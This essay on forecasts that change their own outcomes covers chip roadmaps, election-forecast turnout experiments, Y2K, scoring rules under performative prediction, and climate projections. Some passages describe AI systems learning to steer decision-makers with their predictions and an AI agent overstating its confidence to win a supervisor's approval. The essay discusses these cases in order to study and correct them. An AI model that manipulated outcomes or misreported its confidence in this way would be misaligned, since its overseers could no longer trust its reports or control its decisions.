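Forecasts can also get credit for outcomes they helped to produce. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had doubled every year since 1959 and predicted that this would continue for another ten years. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. The industry roughly kept to that pace for decades, and by the 1990s Moore was calling Moore's law more or less self-fulfilling.

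That could plausibly have happened through the chip industry's roadmaps, which listed what each generation of chips would need and when. The American industry published them from the early 1990s, and from the late 1990s until 2016 it did so with companies from other countries. A chip needs lenses, chemicals, machines and design software from many different firms. In the terms of the earlier examples, everyone in the industry is a tracker. A machine maker that expects its customers to want smaller circuits in three years can start work now, and a chip company that falls behind the schedule can expect to lose sales.

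Moore drew his line through existing data, so his article can't have started the trend, and neither can the formal roadmaps, which came more than 25 years later. But the roadmaps might have changed the pace. In the late 1990s new generations arrived about every two years although the roadmap had allowed three, and later editions brought their dates forward. Companies seem to have tried to beat the published dates. That fits Henshel's point that a self-fulfilling reaction can push the outcome past what was forecast.

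A small change in pace eventually has a large effect. Over twelve years, the number of components grows 16-fold if it doubles every three years and 64-fold if it doubles every two years.

Other industries provide a rough comparison. Béla Nagy and colleagues (2013) examined 62 technologies, including chemicals and solar panels, and found that the costs of many had fallen at a fairly steady percentage rate for years. Most had nothing like the chip roadmaps, so technologies can improve steadily without a famous forecast. However, chips improved faster than almost all the others.

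The industry also missed some of the roadmaps' targets. The 2001 edition expected processors to run at more than 11 gigahertz by 2010, but they stayed at around three or four because faster chips got too hot. Companies had read the speed target in the same document as the targets they met and had the same reasons to pursue it, so publication alone could not make a target come true. The evidence supports the claim that the roadmaps helped suppliers coordinate and probably sped up progress for a while, but not the claim that the industry made Moore's law true by believing in it.

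### Technologies that a survey helped to fund

An official survey can have a similar effect by influencing budgets. If the experts in a Japanese Delphi survey list a technology, a ministry may pay for its development, and an auditor may count the forecast as correct twenty years later. The auditors graded whether the topics came true, but they didn't separate those that would have succeeded anyway from those that succeeded because they were listed.

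A scorer could first check whether a technology already had funding before the survey. Many would have, because experts tend to nominate subjects that people are already working on. The scorer could then compare topics just above and just below a funding cutoff. Suppose a ministry funds the 50 highest-ranked topics out of 100. The topics ranked 46 to 50 should be about as promising as those ranked 51 to 55, so if the first group succeeds much more often over several surveys, the funding probably made the difference.

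Economists have used this method on research grants, with mixed results. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) compared scientists who narrowly won or narrowly lost grants from the US National Institutes of Health. They found that winning raised publications by only about 7%, apparently because many losers found money elsewhere. Sabrina Howell (2017) found that small energy companies that narrowly won an early government grant were about twice as likely to attract venture capital later. Being on an official list may therefore matter most for technologies with few other backers. The size of the effect is unknown for the Japanese surveys, so a scorer should not assume that their correct forecasts came true because they were published.

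### Election forecasts and turnout

Each of these cases happened only once, but with election forecasts, researchers can randomly assign who sees which forecast. US news sites began to publish a candidate's probability of winning alongside the vote share that polls suggested. In 2016 the probabilities they published for Hillary Clinton ranged from about 70% to 99%, and she lost. If her supporters stayed at home because they thought she would win, the forecasts were partly self-defeating.

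*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reports two experiments. In the first, 4,151 people read about an invented Senate race in which they would favour one candidate. Some saw her expected vote share, others her chance of winning, and the rest both. The two numbers came from the same simulated polls. An expected share of 55%, for example, corresponded to an 87% chance of winning.

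| What people saw | Share of the vote they expected | Chance of winning they gave |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the probability of winning expected a landslide. Nearly 9% of those who saw only the probability appear to have read it as a share of the vote. But about 93% of people in every group said they would vote, so the forecasts barely affected their stated plans.

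The second experiment charged people to vote, rather than relying on what they said. The 1,171 participants played five rounds of a game between two teams. They started with $15, gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it did not. Voting for their team cost $1 and supposedly raised its chance of winning. Before deciding whether to vote, each player saw a forecast that the researchers had chosen at random.

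Players voted less when the forecast was more lopsided. A forecast probability 20 points from even odds, such as 70%, cut voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and one 40 points from even odds cut it by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2). The team's projected share of the vote had no detectable effect, but this is weak evidence that it had no effect. The estimated effect per percentage point was similar (0.13, against 0.17 for the probability), but it was very imprecise because the projected shares varied only between 40% and 60%.

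A rational player would hardly ever have voted in this game, because a vote cost $1 and was worth casting only if it had at least a 25% chance of deciding a $4 difference. Players voted anyway, which suggests that they were asking roughly whether their vote might matter. Real voters may do something similar, but they also have habits, friends and a sense of duty that the game left out.

Voting also fell by about the same amount whether the forecast favoured the player's team or the other one. If both sides lose the same share of their voters, the result doesn't change, so the forecast doesn't defeat itself. But Westwood and colleagues argue that Democrats saw more of the forecasts in 2016, because the sites that published them had left-leaning audiences.

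An invented example shows how much that could matter. Suppose 52,000 people would vote for the favourite and 48,000 for her opponent, and that 7% of those who see a forecast stay at home. If 30% of her voters and 15% of his see it, she loses 1,092 votes and he loses 504. Her lead shrinks from 4 percentage points to about 3.5. In 2016 Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2 points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8, so a shift of that size could have made her lose Michigan but not the other two, and she needed all three. Somewhat different exposure would change the answer. The researchers said in *Response to FiveThirtyEight’s Podcast about our paper, “Projecting confidence”* that their work could not settle whether forecasts had been decisive in 2016.

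### What the critics said

Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, said that the study contradicted itself because people who saw probabilities were underconfident. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2020), in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, could not see where Silver got this. The evidence is in the table above, where people who saw an 87% chance of winning put it at about 70%. But the same people expected the candidate to get almost 65% of the vote. They were underconfident about who would win and overconfident about the margin, and the experiment can't show which belief keeps people at home.

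Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar studies with Lucy Shen, raised a more serious challenge. In a combined sample of 854, they found the same misreading of probabilities but no significant effect on whether people intended to vote. Urminsky also pointed out that the misreading is small in a close race, where the two kinds of forecast look much alike, and large in a lopsided race, where a huge number of people would have to stay at home to change the winner. One of the researchers behind the original study replied that intentions are a poor measure when nearly everyone says they will vote. Gelman thought the null result was too noisy to settle anything and remained unsure whether forecasts could swing an election.

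Later work has found stronger evidence for the misreading than for the effect on turnout. Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations*, showed 2,934 people a real forecast shortly before the 2022 French presidential election. On average, those who saw only probabilities expected Emmanuel Macron's vote share to be about five percentage points higher than people who saw no forecast did, which made their expectations less accurate. But the probabilities helped people name the two candidates who would reach the second round.

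In *Swaying the Public*, Yang, Cai and colleagues found an effect on participation in the opposite direction. They built a working forecast site for the 2022 US governor elections and followed 1,327 people in 15 states. Seeing the forecasts slightly increased people's intention to take part and made their emotions stronger. Like Urminsky and Shen, they measured intentions rather than votes.

Field experiments can measure turnout itself, though they have mostly tested polls and messages about how close a race is. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (*One in a Million*, 2020) gave people polls that showed either a close race or a comfortable lead. People changed their beliefs but were no more or less likely to vote, and a much larger trial in 2014 also found little effect. Gerber and colleagues warn that their conclusion depends on how far the polls moved people's beliefs. But Biggers, Hendry and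 Huber (*Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, 2024) found that messages meant to make a race seem closer did raise turnout.

The biggest effect comes from nearly certain information. Westwood and colleagues cite a study which found that turnout in French overseas territories was 12 percentage points lower when people there still voted after the mainland's exit polls had come out. A forecast of 85% months ahead leaves much more doubt about the result than an exit poll does. The kind of election matters too. *About those claims that the election forecasts hurt the Democrats in November* (2021), a post on Gelman's blog, suggests that polls can easily affect a primary with many similar candidates, but much less easily a general election between two parties.

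An error in 2018 gave clearer evidence of a forecast changing behaviour, though in trading rather than voting. On the night of the congressional elections, FiveThirtyEight's live model processed partial counts incorrectly and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Odds on the betting site PredictIt then moved above 50%, and US government bond yields rose by two to four hundredths of a percentage point. Because the forecast was an error, the traders can't have been reacting to good news for the Republicans, although some may have misread the same counts themselves.

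Together, these studies give good evidence that a published probability changes what people believe, and some evidence that it changes costly choices in a laboratory game. The evidence that it changes real elections is thin and contradictory.

### When "our warning worked" is an excuse

After any quiet outcome, a foresight body can say that its warning worked. Quiggin recalls in his blog post *Y2K* that "everyone claimed victory" after New Year's Day 2000. Sceptics said they had been right, the people who had run the repairs took credit for the calm, and some believers in a total collapse said it had happened and someone was hiding it.

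The excuse that a forecast failed because people heeded its warning is sometimes true, as it was for the ozone layer. But it should count only if its defenders can name evidence that would prove them wrong. The same goes for the claim that a forecast brought about its own success or failure.

| Claim | Evidence that would defeat it |
|---|---|
| Repairs prevented a collapse in 2000 | Similar organisations that made no repairs, and got no corrected software from suppliers, had no more serious failures |
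| The CFC controls protected the ozone layer | Ozone kept falling at the old rate long after chlorine had declined |
| Changes in behaviour prevented most of the projected deaths in spring 2020 | Places where the virus was spreading and people kept up normal contact had few deaths |
| The roadmaps sped up progress in chips | The pace was the same before and after the roadmaps, or rose equally in similar industries without them |
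| A survey made a technology succeed by attracting money | Topics just below the funding cutoff succeeded as often as those just above it |
| A forecast cost the favourite an election | Voters who saw the forecast at random turned out as often as those who did not, on both sides |

Some of this evidence is cheap to collect, but only for a short time. In January 2000, a government could have sampled a few thousand small businesses, half with Y2K repairs and half without, and counted the computer failures in each group. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion on Y2K, but its official report afterwards was 17 pages long and did not analyse costs and benefits.

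Quiggin attributes the lack of interest to how blame would have fallen. An official who opposed the repairs would have faced ruin, and perhaps a lawsuit, if anything had failed, while one who approved them risked almost nothing, because a quiet new year would look like success. Afterwards, nobody who had supported the spending had a reason to find out whether it had been necessary. He recommends evaluating preventive programmes after they end and formally assigning someone to argue against the consensus, as the Catholic Church once did with its "devil's advocate" in debates over new saints.

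## Scoring rules when the forecast affects the outcome

Comparisons, simulations and near misses help a scorer judge a forecast after the event. A scoring rule also influences what a foresight body publishes beforehand, because a body that knows the rule has a reason to publish whatever scores well. Under a proper scoring rule, the body gets its best expected score by reporting its true belief, but only if publishing the forecast doesn't change the chance of the event. If people react to the forecast, the body can also improve its score by publishing one that makes the outcome easier to predict.

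### How the Brier score rewards a false forecast

If the chance of the event is r(p) once the body has published p, the expected Brier loss is

r(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − r(p))p² = p² + r(p)(1 − 2p).

For the AI firms that might stop testing their models, r(p) was 0.1 + 0.6p, so the loss is

p² + (0.1 + 0.6p)(1 − 2p) = 0.1 + 0.4p − 0.2p².

The only correct forecast is 25%, which has an expected loss of 0.1875. A forecast of 0% is wrong, because the event still has a 10% chance of happening, but its expected loss is only 0.10. Expected loss increases as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, so the body gets its best expected score by announcing that there is no risk.

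The proof that the Brier score is proper split the loss into two parts, and the same split shows what goes wrong here:

(p − r(p))² + r(p)(1 − r(p)).

The first part is the squared error in the forecast. The second measures how unpredictable the event is and is largest when the chance is 50%. A weather forecaster can reduce only the first part, but a body that can influence the event can reduce both, and may accept some error in its forecast to make the event more predictable.

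| Example | Published | Resulting chance | Squared error | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI firms | 0% | 10% | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| AI firms | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| AI firms | 60% | 46% | 0.020 | 0.248 | 0.268 |
| Power grid | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Power grid | 42.5% | 38.75% | 0.001 | 0.237 | 0.239 |
| Power grid | 60% | 30% | 0.090 | 0.210 | 0.300 |

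In the grid example, where r(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p, the expected loss is 0.6 − 1.7p + 2p², which is lowest at a forecast of 42.5%, close to the correct 40%.

The distortion is smaller in the grid example for two reasons. First, a false report adds more error when the forecast is self-defeating. Raising the report by ten points adds fifteen points of error because the chance of the event moves the other way. When the forecast is self-fulfilling, lowering the report by ten points adds only four points of error because the chance moves in the same direction as the report. Second, the grid's correct forecast is nearer to 50%, where a small change in the chance hardly affects how predictable the event is.

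Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives a formula for any best report between 0% and 100%:

p − r(p) = r′(p) × (p − ½),

where r′(p) is the number of points by which the chance moves for each extra point in the forecast. In the grid example, the error is −0.5 × −7.5 points, or 3.75 points.

Self-defeating forecasts are not always so harmless. In the threshold example, where the government acts only on forecasts above 50%, a forecast of exactly 50% has the lowest expected loss, 0.25. A forecast of 51% has a slightly higher expected loss, 0.258, so the rule discourages the agency from adding the one percentage point that would prompt the government to protect the grid.

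The newspaper that forecasts a bank run has a worse incentive. If it forecasts either 10% or 90%, the forecast will be correct and its loss will average 0.09. If it announces that a run is certain, its loss will average only 0.054, because the announcement raises the chance of a run to almost 95%.

To exploit a scoring rule deliberately, a body has to know roughly how people will respond to its forecasts, but it could also exploit the rule unintentionally. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists selection among the ways that AI systems could come to make self-serving predictions. Selection could have a similar effect on institutions if governments keep funding the bodies with the best scores, and some of those bodies happen to publish forecasts that make events more predictable.

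### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers call this problem performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the field to a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues. A standard example is a bank that predicts which customers will fail to repay a loan and charges the riskier ones more interest, which makes them more likely to default.

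The field calls a prediction performatively stable if it is the best one for the outcomes it causes, and performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss once each prediction's own effects are included. For the AI firms, 25% is stable and 0% is optimal. A researcher can check stability using only the outcomes that follow one prediction, but checking optimality also requires knowing what would follow every other prediction.

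Kehrenberg and colleagues think the optimum is usually more desirable because its loss is lower. That makes sense if the loss measures something the user wants to reduce. But when a foresight body is scored on accuracy, the optimum can be a forecast that falsely reassures people.

A stable forecast can still score badly. Perdomo proves that a perfectly calibrated predictor can explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the worst possible loss. Suppose, for example, that the event's probability always equals the published forecast, so r(p) = p. Every forecast is then calibrated, but a forecast of 50% has an expected squared error of 0.25, while forecasts of 0% and 100% have none.

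Researchers have proposed several repairs. For a body that forecasts a one-off event, their usefulness depends mainly on what information they require. A scoring rule can set incentives for a single forecast, because the body can calculate its expected loss in advance, but nobody can estimate a probability from one outcome. The body may also become cautious when it makes a single high-profile forecast. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that a rule may be proper for forecasters who care only about their average reward but not for those who dislike risk. A risk-averse agency might publish 50%, which loses 0.25 whatever happens, to avoid the chance of a larger loss.

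### Audits and fixed pay

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studied whether audits would keep forecasters honest. In one model, the chance of the event moves part of the way towards the forecast. The curve for the AI firms is an example, although Chan would treat 25%, not 10%, as the chance without a forecast. In another model, extreme forecasts pull the chance back towards 50%, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory looks certain. The expected penalty from an audit grows with the gap between the forecast and the chance without a forecast.

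Chan proved that in these models no strictly proper rule makes the honest report the best one, however large the penalty, unless the original chance is 0%, 50% or 100%. The penalty grows roughly with the square of the gap between the given and honest reports, while the gain from influencing the outcome grows in proportion to the gap, so the gain from a small lie exceeds the penalty. For the AI firms, an expected penalty equal to the squared gap raises the best report from 0% to about 6%, and a penalty five times as large raises it to about 22%. Larger penalties bring it closer to 25% without reaching it.

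Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed amount and keeping the audits. The forecaster then gains nothing by influencing the event and can only lose by misreporting.

A government could do this for a one-off event, because the audit doesn't depend on the outcome. An auditor could compare the published probability with the agency's internal papers to test what Murphy called consistency. But Chan's model assumes that auditors are more likely to catch bigger lies, and he concedes that a false forecast may look as plausible as the true one. Fixed pay also gives the agency no reason to learn more, since it would pass the audit if it did no research and honestly reported its ignorance.

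### A different proper scoring rule

Oesterheld and colleagues looked for a scoring rule that rewards fixed points better than the Brier score does. They proved that under any smooth, strictly proper rule, the best-scoring report is almost never exactly a fixed point when the response function is smooth and drawn at random from a broad class.

For yes/no events, a scoring rule can bring the best report as close to a fixed point as the scorer likes if there is a known limit on how fast the chance of the event changes with the forecast. Let G(p) be the best expected score a forecaster can get when the chance is p, with higher scores better. The slope of G is the reward for moving the chance, and its curvature is the penalty for misreporting. The error in the best report equals the forecaster's influence on the chance, r′(p), multiplied by the slope and divided by the curvature.

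If G is the exponential function e^(Kp), the steepness divided by the curvature is 1/K everywhere, so a large K makes the error small. With K = 60, the best report for the AI firms is 27.5%, and the resulting chance is 26.5%.

However, the stakes under that rule are impractical. It penalizes the same small misreport about ten trillion times as heavily when the chance is 75% as when it is 25%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that stakes vary exponentially under every rule with this kind of accuracy. They note that nobody could realistically offer an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half.

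The rule needs no repetition, so a scorer could in principle use it for a one-off event, but few institutions could set such payments or know the limit on their own influence. A government that acts only above a threshold violates the assumption, because the chance of the event jumps at that threshold. If there are several fixed points, the rule still favours the highest or the lowest. For example, the exponential rule above would favour a forecast of a 90% chance of a bank run over a forecast of 10%.

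For more than two outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. An agency that assigns probabilities to "no attack", "a minor attack" and "a major attack" would still have an incentive to misreport, and the unavoidable error grows with the agency's influence on the outcome.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated the errors under the Brier score. With five outcomes and 948 randomly generated responses, the average distance between the published probabilities and the resulting ones was 0.10, roughly equivalent to a forecast seven points too high on one outcome and seven too low on another. The distance exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the runs. Real responses may be very different from these random ones, so the figures show only that large errors are easy to produce.

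For yes/no events, even a forecast with weak influence on the outcome can score best by being inaccurate. Suppose that reporting a probability p makes the event's actual probability r(p) = 0.1 + 0.2p. The accurate forecast is 12.5%, because reporting it makes the actual probability 12.5%. But a report of 0% gets the best expected Brier score, even though it leaves a 10% chance that the event happens.

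Prediction markets avoid some of this. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that if each trader has little effect on the price, the market settles close to a fixed point, because no single trader can gain much by influencing the event. A market can cover a one-off event, but it needs many small traders, and it might settle on the forecast that makes a bank run likely.

### Why no ordinary rule always works

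A forecaster can remove some of the forecast's influence on the outcome by giving a separate probability of the outcome under each action the government might take. Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules can still reward false forecasts, because the forecast may affect which action the government chooses.

Suppose the risk of an attack is 50% under the current security plan and 10% under a new one. The government will adopt the new plan only if the agency forecasts a risk below 10% under that plan. If the agency honestly forecasts 10%, the government keeps the old plan and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the agency forecasts 9%, the government adopts the new plan and the expected loss is about 0.09.

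The theorem applies to any ordinary rule that can give a slightly wrong forecast of a predictable event a better expected score than a correct forecast of an unpredictable one. The usual proper scoring rules all do this. Under each such rule, a forecaster could expect a better score by lying if the government reacted to forecasts in a certain way. A scorer who knows how the government decides may still be able to design a rule that works for that particular reaction.

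### Competition between forecasters

The lie in the grid example helped the public, but the same incentive can do harm. In an example Hudson takes from Othman and Sandholm, one policy has a 50% chance of success and another has a 25% chance, and the government picks whichever has the better forecast. A lone forecaster can improve their expected score by claiming that the first policy has only a 20% chance. The government then picks the worse policy, whose outcome is easier to predict.

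Subtracting the loss of a fixed baseline does not solve the problem, because it gives a body a reason to push events away from the baseline's forecast. Suppose a body's score is its improvement on a constant forecast of 10%. For the AI firms, the report that scores best is then 100%. Publishing it raises the chance to 70%, where the baseline's loss is 0.57 and the body's is 0.30, an improvement of 0.27. The correct forecast of 25% would improve on the baseline by only 0.02.

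Hudson replaces the baseline with a rival forecaster who is also trying to be accurate. Two or more forecasters estimate the probability of the outcome under each action the government might take. Each is scored on how much more accurate they were than the others about the action the government took, and the scores add up to zero. Making the outcome more predictable helps every forecaster equally, so it gives none of them an advantage.

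How the government uses the forecasts also matters. In Hudson's main version, it compares the most favourable forecast for each policy and picks the policy with the best one. If one forecaster says 20% for the first policy and the other honestly says 50%, the government still picks the first policy, and the liar has the worse expected score. If one forecaster instead exaggerates the second policy's chances, the government may pick that policy, but the honest forecaster has the better expected score. Hudson proved that in every equilibrium the government takes its preferred action and all the forecasters are honest about that action. He also proved that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this.

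The same idea can work for single, unconditional forecasts, which Hudson's theorem does not cover. Suppose two bodies forecast what the AI firms will do, and the firms react to the average. If one publishes 25% and the other 0%, the average is 12.5% and the resulting chance is 17.5%. The first body is wrong by 7.5 points and the second by 17.5, so the falsely reassuring forecast no longer gets the better score. With this linear response, 25% is the best report whatever the rival publishes.

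Hudson tested the method in a small computer environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained in the ordinary way learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions, and their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. Models trained to compete kept improving, and so did the decision-maker's results. Competition also reduced manipulation that a model had already learned.

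Zero-sum scoring is the most practical of the repairs for a one-off event, since a government can ask two bodies for forecasts and score them once. If they publish identical forecasts, both score zero whatever happens, so neither gets credit for good luck. But the proof assumes all the forecasters know the true chances, and real agencies have different information. The scores also have to matter more to the agencies than anything else they could gain. If two security agencies both expect bigger budgets after an alarming forecast, they share an interest in exaggerating, which a zero-sum score does not remove.

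### Scoring only the error

Boeken and colleagues propose a more direct fix. The Brier loss goes wrong because it includes the event's unpredictability, so they would score only the remaining term, (p − r(p))². If a correct forecast exists, publishing it reduces this penalty to zero.

The difficulty is that nobody observes r(p). Boeken and colleagues estimate the squared error from several cases in which people saw the same forecast and took the same action. If the event happened in a share s of n such cases, the estimate is

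(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The subtraction corrects for chance variation in s. If a body publishes 0% for 20 similar cases and the event happens in two of them, the estimate is 0.01 − 0.09/19, or about 0.005. The estimate from any one set of cases can be too high or too low, and even negative, but on average it equals the true squared error.

The incentives work with two cases but not with one. The squared error (p − r(p))² expands to p² − 2p·r(p) + r(p)². A single outcome gives an unbiased estimate of r(p), but not of r(p)². With two independent cases, the event happens in both with probability r(p)², so the scorer can estimate the last term by checking whether it did.

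A body with one national forecast therefore can't use this method. An agency that issued the same warning to 20 similar power companies could use it if the companies responded in the same way and an attack on one did not affect the others. Even then, the method would not distinguish good fixed points from bad ones, since the squared error is zero at all of them.

### Sealed forecasts and ranges

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes conditions under which proper scoring still works. One is that the decision-maker acts before reading the forecast, so the forecast can't affect the outcome. A government could apply this to a one-off event by asking outside forecasters for sealed predictions and opening them afterwards.

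However, the outsiders must not control the public forecast. A body that wrote both forecasts could tell the public that the chance of firms dropping safety tests was 0%, seal a correct forecast of 10%, and lose only 0.09. Sealed forecasts also measure the outsiders' accuracy, which may be weak evidence about the published report.

When several forecasts would be correct, someone has to choose between them. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, worries that an AI system could use this choice to steer events, and proposes that it publish a range fixed by a rule instead. In the simplest version, the range runs from the chance of the event without any forecast to the fixed point reached by repeatedly correcting the forecast from there. This range is 10–25% for the AI firms and 10–30% for a bank with a 30% chance of a run without a forecast.

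This version assumes that a higher forecast never lowers the chance of the event, so it does not apply to most warnings. It also assumes that people's reaction to a range falls within the span of their reactions to the individual numbers in it. A body could publish such a range for a one-off event, but proper scoring rules for ranges are hard to design. Heitzig would instead score the system's predictions of how people would respond to each possible report. A one-off event can test only the prediction for the report that the system published.

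### When the forecaster wants a particular decision

A foresight body may also care about the decision, for example because a high forecast would bring it a larger budget. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) study an agent that receives both a score for accuracy and permission to act based on its report. Their main application is an AI system that states how confident it is before a supervisor approves its plan.

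They show that the supervisor can allow for the exaggeration by setting a higher threshold for approval. Suppose the supervisor wants to approve plans with at least a 50% chance of success, and approval is worth as much to the agent as 0.04 on the Brier score. An agent who believes the chance is 50% would expect to lose (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04 by claiming 70%, which is exactly what approval is worth. The supervisor should therefore approve only reports of 70% or more. Claiming at least that much is worthwhile for agents with better plans but not for those with worse ones, so the supervisor approves the right plans even though many of the reports are false.

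This works for a single decision, but only if the supervisor knows how much the agent values approval. A ministry would have to know how much accuracy its foresight body would sacrifice for a larger budget. The model also assumes that the report does not change the plan's chance of success, so it doesn't cover a warning that leads the government to reduce the risk.

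## Scoring forecasts that depend on what governments do

The agency that warns about the power grid could instead publish a conditional forecast that gives a 60% chance of an attack if the government does nothing and a 10% chance if it tightens security. This pair of numbers is correct whatever the government does, whereas no single number was correct in the threshold example, where the government acts only on forecasts above 50%.

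Boeken and colleagues proved that a correct conditional forecast is sure to exist only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action it names.

The grid report does not meet this condition if attackers learn of a weakness from it, because publication then raises the risk under both plans. The agency can also condition its forecasts on whether attackers know of the weakness, but it then has four cases to forecast instead of two.

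The phrase "tightens security" is also too vague. A government that reads "60%" might spend £1 billion, and one that reads "90%" might spend £5 billion. Both would have tightened security, but the remaining risk would differ depending on the number the agency published. The agency could make the phrase precise by listing specific repairs and a deadline.

A hidden common cause can also violate the condition. Suppose the government also tightens security whenever its spies hear of a planned attack. After a mild public forecast, it would act only on such a tip, so it would act only when the danger was unusually high. After an alarming forecast, it would act with or without a tip, so the danger would typically be ordinary. The correct probability for "if security is tightened" therefore depends on what the agency publishes, even though the repairs work equally well in both cases.

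### Only one branch happens

A scorer can check only the forecast for the action the government took. Suppose the government tightens security and no attack comes. The agency's 10% forecast receives a Brier penalty of 0.01. A scaremonger who published "95% if nothing is done, 10% if security is tightened" receives the same penalty, and nothing that happens on the protected grid can show that 95% was too high. Mearsheimer's forecast about a Europe without NATO went untested for the same reason.

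Scoring does penalize some false forecasts. If the agency had said "5% if nothing is done", the government would have left the grid alone, the true risk would have been 60%, and the agency's expected loss would have been 0.54. A government that picks the option with the best forecast will try any option that the forecast makes look too good, but it will reject one that looks too bad, so that forecast is never tested. Exaggerating the danger of inaction is therefore much safer for a forecaster than understating it.

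A forecaster can even improve their expected score by understating an option's prospects, as in Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm's example of the two policies. In 2010 they proved that if the government always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can ensure that a single forecaster reveals which option is best.

A scoring rule that treats good and bad outcomes differently can remove a forecaster's incentive to steer a government toward a worse policy. Boeken and colleagues describe a rule that mainly rewards good outcomes and adds a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make a worse policy worth recommending. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores 0, and the accuracy bonus is 0.2 × (1 − Brier loss). In Othman and Sandholm's example, the policies have a 50% and a 25% chance of success, so an honest forecaster expects a score of 0.5 +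 0.15 = 0.65. One who steers the government to the worse policy expects at most 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41.

To set the bonus, the government must know the smallest possible difference in value between its options and be able to put a number on every outcome. Hudson points out that this is often hard, and that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the decision-maker wants or can honestly report. The method would also pay a foresight body mostly for good luck and good policy. It still doesn't test the 95%, since the forecaster loses nothing by exaggerating the risk of an option the government was going to reject anyway.

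### Choosing at random

Chen, Kash and colleagues proved in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that no scoring rule can make forecasters honest about every option unless every option has some chance of being chosen. A government that wants this honesty must therefore sometimes take options it doesn't want.

In the proof, two experts agree about everything except what would happen if the government did nothing. If the government is certain to act, payments can depend only on what happens after it acts, which the experts agree about. They therefore expect the same payment for any given report, so under any payment rule, a report that is the single best choice for one expert is also the single best choice for the other.

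Chen and colleagues' remedy is for the government to choose at random and for the scorer to divide the score by the probability of the choice made. Suppose the government tightens security with 95% probability and does nothing with 5%. If it does nothing, the scorer multiplies the Brier loss by 20 to make up for how rarely that happens. The honest agency's expected loss is 0.24 for its forecast about inaction plus 0.09 for its forecast about action, or 0.33 in total. The scaremonger's is 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45. Neither can gain by steering the government, because the probabilities of the two choices cancel out of the total.

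This works for a single decision, at least as an incentive. But the government will act 19 times out of 20, and the scorer will still learn nothing about the 95%.

The randomness also raises the overall risk of an attack, from 10% to 12.5% if the grid is left unprotected one time in twenty. No minister would want to explain after an attack that the grid had been left unprotected at random. Chen and colleagues called such randomizing "simply not credible behavior" even in a much milder case, where a manager must risk hiring the slower of two software developers. Making the unwanted choice rarer doesn't help much, because the scorer then has to multiply the loss by more. The multiplier is 1,000 at one chance in a thousand, and as the chance approaches zero, the most the government might have to pay grows without limit. Hudson adds that decision-makers may not know the exact probability of each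 choice, which the formula requires.

Governments sometimes use lotteries when they can't serve everyone at once. In 2008 Oregon drew names to decide who could apply for limited places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A security ministry with money to protect 15 of 20 power companies this year could draw lots to choose which 15 go first, then score the agency's forecasts for both the protected companies and the five still waiting. A lottery wouldn't work for a decision that covers the whole country, such as whether to ban a technology.

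Hudson's competition between forecasters removes the incentive to steer the decision without needing a lottery, but it does little to test forecasts about the rejected option. Hudson proved that forecasters would be honest about every option if the government promised to take whichever one they disagreed about. In theory they would then all agree, and the government would be free to take the best option. But real experts often disagree honestly, and the government would then have to adopt a policy because its advisers disagreed about it.

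### Climate projections

Climate scientists have found a better way to score conditional forecasts, because they can measure the condition on a continuous scale. A climate projection estimates how much the world will warm if greenhouse gases and other influences follow a given path. Scientists measure the combined effect of these influences on the Earth's energy balance, called forcing, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Publishing a projection can affect future temperatures only by changing what people emit, and therefore the forcing. This is close to what Boeken and colleagues' theorem requires.

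*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues) examined 17 projections published from 1970 to 2001. It first compared the projected rate of warming with the observed rate up to 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came earlier. Ten of the 17 were consistent with the observed rate, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Of the other seven, four projected too much warming and three too little.

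Then they divided the warming by the change in forcing, in both the models and the real world, and compared the results. By this measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent. The reasoning is that a climate modeller should understand the physics but can't be expected to foresee economic growth, new technology and policy.

James Hansen's 1988 projection, the most famous of these, featured in testimony to Congress. The scenario he called the most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%. But it also assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did, so per unit of forcing the model overestimated warming by only about a fifth, which is within the uncertainty. Much of the excess forcing came from methane and halocarbons, the family of gases that includes CFCs, so some of Hansen's error probably reflects the success of the Montreal Protocol. A scorer who adjusts for forcing can remove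 that effect without deciding whether anyone's warning caused the treaty.

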